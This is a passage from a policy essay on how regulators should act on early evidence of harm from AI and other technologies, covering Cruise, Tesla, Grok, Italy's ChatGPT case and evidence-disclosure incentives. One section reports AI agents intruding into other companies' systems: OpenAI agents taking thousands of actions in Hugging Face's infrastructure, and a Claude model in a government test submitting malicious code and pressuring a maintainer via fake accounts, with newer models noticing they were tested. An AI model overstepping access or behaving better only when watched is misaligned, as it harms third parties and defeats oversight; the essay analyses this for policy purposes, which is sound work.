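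In the second stage, in November 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the authority no longer had jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, a company with its main establishment in one member state deals chiefly with that state's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, and the court held that Italy should then have passed on the unfinished case. This objection would not have arisen if the Italian authority had decided the case within ten and a half months of the block.

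ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) stresses that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, and that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures. So the annulment does not show that the 2023 block was a false alarm. A commentator at Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) had doubted that such a large fine was proportionate, but found the underlying violations hard to dispute. Three years after the leak, however, Italy had no final ruling on whether the suspicion that led it to block ChatGPT was correct.

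### Cruise's driverless permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had taken a limited step against Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, before the accident that led to the suspension. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that its officials had seen the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. The DMV obtained the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits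 for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

A single crash can be strong evidence of a particular fault, even though it is weak evidence of how often a fleet injures people. In this crash, the software failed to recognise that a person was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to fix the fault, which it estimated could otherwise contribute to a serious collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare might have justified only a software update and a smaller fleet. Suspending the permits was reasonable mainly because the DMV could no longer rely on what the company told it, and officials had good evidence of that by 24 October.

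Later findings mostly supported them. A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators more than a plan to deceive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

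The suspension had no end date, and Cruise never carried paying passengers in driverless cars in California again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The suspension was therefore only part of the reason, but it was a provisional measure that lasted as long as the business did. The DMV could have limited the risk of a provisional measure becoming permanent by publishing conditions for restoring a small fleet, such as a certain number of miles with safety drivers and a check of the new software.

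### Tesla and the steps to a recall

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator that investigated Waymo, usually acts in three steps. In a preliminary evaluation, it collects complaints and asks the manufacturer for data. If the concern remains, it starts an engineering analysis, in which it gathers more detailed data and sometimes runs its own tests. The last step is a recall, which manufacturers usually begin themselves once they expect the agency to demand one. If a company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after giving it a chance to respond, and the company can challenge the order in court.

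In August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed while the driver supervises. Since January 2018, Teslas using Autopilot or a related feature had crashed at 11 scenes where emergency crews were at work, injuring 17 people and killing one. Ten months later the agency upgraded the inquiry, which had initially covered about 765,000 cars, to an engineering analysis. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, although the company disagreed with the agency's analysis.

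An inquiry was the right first response to 11 crashes at emergency scenes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The crashes were similar enough to suggest a common cause, but they were few compared with the number of cars, and nobody outside Tesla could easily tell how many such scenes Autopilot had passed safely. The agency could reasonably have opened the inquiry sooner, though, because the pattern had been building for more than three years.

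The 28 months that followed are harder to defend. When NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. None of the agency's three steps restricts a car before a recall, so it could only keep investigating or seek a recall. A provisional measure could have required stricter driver monitoring on new software versions while the analysis continued.

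Software has also made recalls much less burdensome. A recall used to mean bringing millions of cars to garages, which was a good reason to demand strong evidence first. Tesla sent out its remedy over the air. A needless recall of that kind wastes far less money, so it should require less evidence. Waymo's recall for the school bus fault came 54 days after NHTSA opened its inquiry, which shows that the same steps can be quick when the fault is clear and the company cooperates.

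On the day NHTSA closed its analysis, it opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's recall update worked, because crashes had continued in updated cars. Checking whether a remedy worked is a useful third stage. The Italian authority needed it too, since Luka's age checks were still deficient nearly two years after the authority had agreed to let Replika return.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results in public, so the evidence was unusually strong from the start, and there was little doubt that the harm was real or where it came from. Officials had to decide how much of the service to restrict and how quickly.

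Speed mattered more than in the other cases because, at the peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour, each day of delay meant some 160,000 more images. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers, so fewer people could abuse it, but the abuse continued. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised safeguards.

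Other authorities investigated without blocking the service. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general did so on 14 January and two days later demanded that xAI, Grok's developer, stop producing the images. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings. The order to keep documents was a sensible first step because it protected the evidence and burdened only X.

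What officials knew justified the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, but the blocks were broader than necessary because people lost a general-purpose chatbot over one function. An order to switch off the editing of real people's photographs would have prevented most of the harm with much less disruption to other users. However, a country may have no practical way to enforce such an order against a foreign company, whereas it can make internet providers block a website. If so, the block was the only measure the authority could be sure would work, and it was reasonable to lift it quickly.

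No one can tell how much the blocks contributed to X's change of policy, because Britain, the EU, California and several Asian governments all pressured the company within about two weeks, and advertisers and the public were complaining too.

### AI agents in other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, the warning signs came from tests, and the people running them were not always the first to notice. Easterly reports in the Oman Observer that OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's systems before Hugging Face contained the intrusion. Because OpenAI was slow to recognise the agents as its own, it did not know it should stop them, though it was best able to, and Hugging Face had to respond without knowing who was attacking it.

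The Anthropic incident was different because a public body, the UK AI Security Institute, ran the test. The institute had given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code and also used its fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer.

The institute then repeated the scenario to find out why the incident had happened. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. Few authorities can produce this kind of second-stage evidence, which took the institute about three months. But the institute was investigating an accident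 in its own test, and an outside body should check that sort of work.

The main formal response from a regulator was the EU AI Office's requests for information, which the office could not have enforced before August. Public accounts describe demands for documents rather than any restriction on the models. The US government's shutdown of Mythos concerned a separate vulnerability.

Asking for information was a reasonable first step, but a weak one on its own. The companies accepted that the intrusions had happened. It was uncertain whether the same models would do this in ordinary use, so a recall would have been premature, but that uncertainty did not affect the case for restricting the tests. An authority with the power to do so could have told laboratories to disconnect such tests from the internet until they had shown that their agents could not reach outsiders. Customers would have lost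 nothing, though the tests would have been somewhat less realistic and the laboratories might have been delayed by a few weeks.

Such an order should also have required laboratories to warn anyone whose systems their agents might have entered. If an agent can take thousands of actions before anyone stops it, even a reporting deadline of a few days leaves the victim to deal with the attack alone.

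### What a handful of cases cannot show

None of the five AI cases in the table looks like a clear false alarm, but that is poor evidence that false alarms are rare. Even if the cases were a random sample and authorities had been right in all five, the true share of false alarms could be as high as 45%, because at that rate five correct actions in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. The cases are also not a random sample, because they became well known through the popularity of the products or the vividness of the harm. If a small company had withdrawn a harmless product after an official letter, it would probably not have made the news.

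The cases also cannot show whether acting early works better than waiting. That would require comparing them with similar signals that authorities did not act on, including the many that presumably faded away. A bad outcome does not prove that a decision was wrong, either. Ford's advisers had sound reasons to buy a vaccine that turned out to be unnecessary, and an authority that ignored the same evidence would have seemed right by the following spring.

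Later findings are an imperfect check on the first decision because they often concern a different issue. The Italian authority suspected that chatbots were exposing children to harm, and eventually ruled on privacy notices, legal bases and age checks. The Rome court ruled on jurisdiction, and Cruise's admission concerned a false report rather than how safely its cars drove. Tesla's recall came closest to testing the original suspicion, but nobody published a crash rate for similar driving with and without Autopilot. To learn whether its early decisions are sound, an authority has to record the suspected harm at the outset and measure it later, even when a different violation by the company is easier to prove.

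## When the regulated company controls the evidence

Wald's test, CUSUM and e-values all assume that the same cases will arrive in the same order however strict the authority's threshold is. That is true of coin tosses, but a company that runs its own tests can respond to the threshold by changing which evidence exists and which the authority sees. It may decide not to test, stop as soon as the results look good, repeat a test that went badly, or publish only what helps it.

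### Paying for a lucky result

Suppose a company knows that its product is worthless. A trial costs 10, approval would earn 500, and the trial wrongly approves 5% of worthless products. The company expects to earn 0.05 × 500 = 25, so after paying for the trial it gains 15 on average by applying. If the trial wrongly approved only 1%, the company would expect to earn 5 and would lose 5 by applying. With α for the false-approval rate, C for the cost of the trial and R for the earnings, bluffing loses money when

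α < C/R,

which here is 10/500, or 2%.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory of regulation on this comparison. In one of its examples, there are 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, and the trial approves 5% of the worthless drugs and 80% of the effective ones. If every company applies, 56% of the approved drugs are worthless. If a trial costs 10 and an approved drug earns 500, cutting the false-approval rate from 5% to 1.9% removes all the false approvals, because a company that knows its drug is worthless would lose money on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. If the same companies kept applying, the cut would remove only about 60% of the false approvals. With the lower rate, a trial of the same size would approve about 66% of effective drugs instead of 80%.

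Hiding failures makes bluffing more profitable. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a company needs 20 trials on average to get one lucky result, so it spends 200 to earn 500. At any rate below 2%, it needs more than 50 trials, which cost more than approval earns. The rule deters even a company that hides every failure, provided that each repeat costs the full 10. But repeating an AI evaluation can be very cheap. If a safety test costs $100,000 and releasing the model earns $1 billion, the test would have to pass fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous models to deter bluffing.

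Bates and colleagues apply the rule to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming that trials cost $50 million and approval earns $10 billion. On average, a company with a placebo would lose $44 million if it had to succeed in two separate trials, about break even if it needed one very strong result, and gain $444 million if success in either of two trials were enough. They describe this last standard as looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

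They propose letting the permitted earnings rise with the evidence. If a trial costs 10 and gives an e-value of 5 against the hypothesis that the product is worthless, the company may earn up to 50. An e-value of 50 would let it earn up to 500. A worthless product has an average e-value of at most 1, so its maker can expect to earn back no more than it spent on the trial. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who does not know how many applicants are bluffing gets the best worst-case result only from contracts that make bluffing unprofitable. An AI authority could cap the number of users instead of the profit, and raise the cap as evidence of safety accumulates. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to trials that change as results come in.

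The weak assumption is that companies know whether their products work. A company that thinks its product has a 5% chance of working would still apply at a false-approval rate of 1.9%, and would expect to gain about 15. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, give the company private beliefs instead of certain knowledge and check their model against drug approval data. They too find that the best p-value threshold depends on who will apply.

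### Approval as persuasion

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) turn Wald's test into a two-player game. A company pays for research at a constant rate, and everyone sees the results. A regulator decides whether to approve the company's product, which is either good or bad. Both players start with the same probability, q, that it is good. Approval earns the company the same amount either way, but the regulator gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad.

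The company keeps researching while q lies between a lower standard, s, and an upper standard, S. It abandons its product if q falls to s and gets approval if q reaches S. In this model, s rises with S because further research is a worse investment when approval is harder to reach. The company therefore gives up sooner after bad news.

A version without discounting shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the approval standard is a 50% chance that the product is good, and research is expensive enough that the company gives up when that chance falls to 10%. Of 1,000 products that each start with a 40% chance of being good, about 400 are good.

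| Approval standard | Company gives up at | Products approved | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 750 | 375 | 25 |
| 70% | 17% | 438 | 131 | 93 |
| 90% | 30% | 165 | 16 | 252 |

When research is costly, the strict standard loses well over half of the good products, and nobody finds out which products those were. If research were free, it would lose none, because the company would never give up.

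Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of organising approval. If the company can make only one request and the regulator can only accept or refuse, the company stops its research as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to accept. If the regulator can keep asking for more research, it sets a higher standard, because it does not pay for the research, and the company gives up sooner. If the regulator can fix the standard in advance, it does best by choosing a standard between these two. Both sides prefer this to open-ended requests for more evidence, so an AI authority should announce its second-stage threshold before the company starts testing, and keep to it. Their main result is that, when research is expensive enough, society does better still under the single-request arrangement, because the company abandons fewer good products.

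These results assume that the regulator can see the research. Henry and Ottaviani note that they also hold if the company keeps its findings private, as long as it can prove whatever it discloses and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. Otherwise the regulator cannot tell a company that has found nothing from one that is hiding something.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

The 2019 model ends at approval. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add a second phase, in which people use the product and evidence keeps arriving. There are now three standards: s, where the company abandons research; S, where the product goes on sale; and z, where someone withdraws it. In the best arrangement for society,

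s ≤ z ≤ S.

A product therefore needs a higher probability of being good to enter the market than to stay on it. Without regulation, the company in the model would skip research, release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

The authority can control release, order withdrawal, or make the company pay for harm. Suppose the company earns 5 a month from a bad product, and society, counting the company's income, loses 20 a month. Making the company pay 25 a month leaves it with a loss of 20, the same as society's. If society also gains 5 a month from a good product, the company's interests match society's, and liability alone gives the best result.

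Most useful products benefit people other than their makers. If society gains 15 a month from a good product and the company still earns 5, a company that pays for all the harm will do too little research and withdraw too early, so the best payment is less than 25. Henry and colleagues find that the right mixture depends on how much of the benefit goes to others. When that share is small, the authority should set S and z at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage excessive research. When it is large, the authority should drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than would otherwise be ideal, to keep the company researching.

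Henry and colleagues assume that the evidence is public, that the regulator pursues society's interest and keeps its promises, and that the company can pay. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, because a severe accident could cost more than a developer owns. According to a Cato Institute brief, small makers of medical devices expect less liability because they can go bankrupt. The same brief found that some devices became safer after the government relaxed its rules and left more to the courts, so liability can work when the threat is credible. In Henry and colleagues' model, it is best to drop liability for very beneficial products. For potential catastrophes, that would leave withdrawal as the main safeguard after release, which may come too late.

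### Why a low threshold can stop companies from looking

A company wants to produce evidence when it needs approval, but it may prefer to have none once its product is on sale. Suppose an internal safety study costs 1 and would save the company 6 on average in later lawsuits and repairs. If the results look bad, the authority restricts the product, which costs the company 20. If one study in five leads to a restriction, the expected cost of a study is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, which is less than the 6 it saves, so the company carries it out. If the authority lowers its threshold so that two in five lead to a restriction, the expected cost rises to 9, so the company doesn't do the study and the authority has less evidence than it would have had under the higher threshold.

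Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study this problem in a model where a company divides its resources between developing a product and looking for harm. They mention OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not provide it, and later disbanded the team. In the model, the regulator can act only once the product is on sale. It can investigate, impose a fine if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

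They find that the rules that lead the regulator to make the best decisions can leave the company with no reason to look:

- If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product when nobody knows how harmful it is. Finding out can only lead to a fine.
- If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes the harm, and then imposes the largest possible fine. The company could avoid the ban by investigating, but the fine would take all its profit.

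To get companies to investigate, the authority has to accept making some worse decisions. It could threaten to ban products with modest expected harm unless the company investigates, or limit the fine when the expected harm is large. In the earlier example, halving the restriction for companies that report their own results would reduce the study's total cost from 9 to 5, and the company would carry it out. However, the restriction on harmful products would then be weaker.

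The model by Figueroa and colleagues probably overstates the problem for AI. They deal mainly with products that nobody can easily change, such as asbestos, and they assume that whatever the company finds becomes public. An AI company can often fix a fault before release, so it has a reason to search privately, but it has much less reason to tell anyone what it finds.

### What companies leave out

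In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that the company, though it fixed the problems, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them. They also quote legal advice telling companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a fault may help the other side in court. A company that follows this advice has no incriminating report to disclose.

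An authority can learn something from a company's silence about a test if it knows that the test took place. In the earlier example, a flag from a study raised the chance of harm from 15% to 59%. If every company runs such a study and publishes only good results, silence is as informative as a flag. If only half the companies run it, a silent company's product has a 22% chance of being harmful, because most silent companies never tested. Requiring companies to register a test before they run it would make silence much more informative.

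Regulators may still draw the wrong conclusion. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers manipulated their samples to win approval, much as theory predicted, but those evaluating the results departed significantly from its predictions.

Casper and colleagues doubt that outside research can fill the gap. They note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, and cite a study in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies. These ties show that companies have influence, but they don't show that any particular result is wrong. Developers also produce some unwelcome evidence themselves, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. Funding probably affects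 which questions researchers ask more than what they find, and an authority can partly correct for that by paying for neglected studies.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment on 5 November 2026 of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Using internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that disclosing it could help other developers go faster. Five days later, the company declared that it had met its own threshold for such acceleration, citing expectations rather than observations.

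The redactions did not hide an unwelcome conclusion. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But other researchers cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its estimate, so they have to trust its judgment. METR's judgment is enough for a first-stage decision, such as requiring more frequent reports. A lasting restriction on Anthropic's research would need a body that could examine the redacted evidence and hear the company's response.

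Earlier reviews show that the terms of access matter a great deal. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR again saw an unredacted report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and commented on the redactions.

The May 2026 review was less reassuring. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the staff survey, whose results it summarised. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence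 out was appropriate. A rule that covers only redactions would not apply to evidence that a company never put in its report.

### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions. If AI really is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how it does so could spread the danger that METR was measuring. Tests for help with weapons raise the same problem, because the most convincing evidence that a model can give dangerous instructions is the instructions themselves. Publishing conversation logs can expose users' secrets. Publishing expensive research also lets rivals use it for free, which gives each company less reason to pay for it.

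Companies can also reasonably fear that the public will treat an ambiguous early result as proof of harm. Staff may stop writing frankly about risks if every message could appear in a newspaper.

These are good arguments against publishing everything, but most are much weaker against showing the evidence to an authority that can keep it secret. Casper and colleagues propose giving the public redacted documents and the authorities complete ones. The authority would need secure systems and staff who won't immediately leave to work for a competitor, because a leak would do real damage. The authority should also receive a list of the relevant evidence the company left out, with reasons, so that someone outside the company can judge whether each omission was justified.

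### Duties to produce evidence

Most of the fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues recommend would require companies to create or share records. Developers would document their models, computing power, security, risk assessments and shutdown procedures, and report on what happens after release. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies, so a developer that kept unusually poor records would be at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues reviewed six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none allowed such comparisons.

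These legal duties stop a company from skipping a study that costs more than it saves, as the company in the earlier example did, but the company will still want to choose an easy test. It can meet a duty to "assess risks" with a long document that contains very little evidence. A duty to check a random sample of conversations each month, using a published definition of a harmful answer, is harder to evade.

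The work burdens small developers more than large ones, and officials need time to read what they collect. Comparison in court could also encourage every company to copy the same cautious template. A sensible start would be a few measurements that an authority has already decided how to use.

### Outside testing and protected reporting

An outside tester can repeat a company's evaluation and notice what it omitted. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence for a joint report. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. AI companies also give METR access to models and let it use them for free. This doesn't necessarily bias its conclusions, but a tester that needs a company's permission to test again has a reason to soften its criticism.

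The authority could choose the tester and pay for the work through a fee on all large developers. This could delay releases, and each new tester adds a risk of leaks. Giving testers access during development, instead of a week before release, would avoid some of the delay.

Employees may know about a danger that the company has kept out of its reports. Casper and colleagues want the law to forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and to reward them for reporting violations. Protecting only reports of violations would leave out employees who report a real danger that no rule yet covers, and such gaps are likely with new technology. Broader protection would bring in more mistaken or malicious reports and could make managers less open with their staff. Both problems are tolerable if reports go confidentially to an authority that starts by requesting documents. The authority should have more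 than one employee's account before it withdraws a product.

### Who has to prove what

At the first stage, the authority should have to show some evidence of harm. At the second, it could require the company to show that the product is safe enough. Hiding evidence would then hurt the company's case, whereas in *Mobley* missing records count against the plaintiffs.

Shifting the burden will cause some harmless products to fail. In the table above, raising the approval standard from 50% to 90% made companies abandon ten times as many good products. Small companies would suffer most because they can least afford the research. Shifting the burden also makes it profitable for a company to pay for a safety test in the hope of passing by luck, so the authority would need to know about every test and keep the chance of a false pass below C/R.

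A narrower shift in the burden of proof would be better for most AI products. The authority would keep the general burden, but if a company failed to keep or hand over legally required records, the authority could assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company. The company could rebut that assumption with other evidence. This targets concealment without requiring anyone to prove that a chatbot will never do harm. A full shift is easier to defend when the possible harm is catastrophic.

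### Expiry when one side can stall

Automatic expiry can reward a company for delay. Suppose a restriction costs a company 2 a month and lapses after six months without new evidence. The company holds data that have a 50% chance of leading to a ban, which would cost it 100. Handing over the data would cost it 50 on average, while withholding them until the restriction lapses would cost it 12.

Pausing the deadline until the data arrive is only a partial remedy, because the company would still gain by withholding them for up to 25 months. If the restriction's monthly cost to the company doubled every month that the data were late, the total would reach 62 after five months. Doubling the cost would be harsh on a company that cannot produce the data for innocent reasons, so a judge or independent panel should be able to grant extensions.

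A permission to sell, such as accelerated approval, reverses the incentives because the product stays on sale while the evidence is late. A provisional release of an AI model should therefore lapse if the developer does not deliver the promised evidence. In both cases, the default should go against whoever is responsible for the missing evidence, so a restriction should end if the authority neglects its own study but continue if the company withholds its logs.

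Constant review also has a drawback. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision. In their model, better information arrives only after a company has acted, when undoing the action is expensive. Hospitals that have rebuilt their procedures around an AI system would likewise face large expenses if its permission lapsed because of a missing form. For such products, the authority should schedule the review early, before many people depend on the system, and allow time to replace it if the permission ends.
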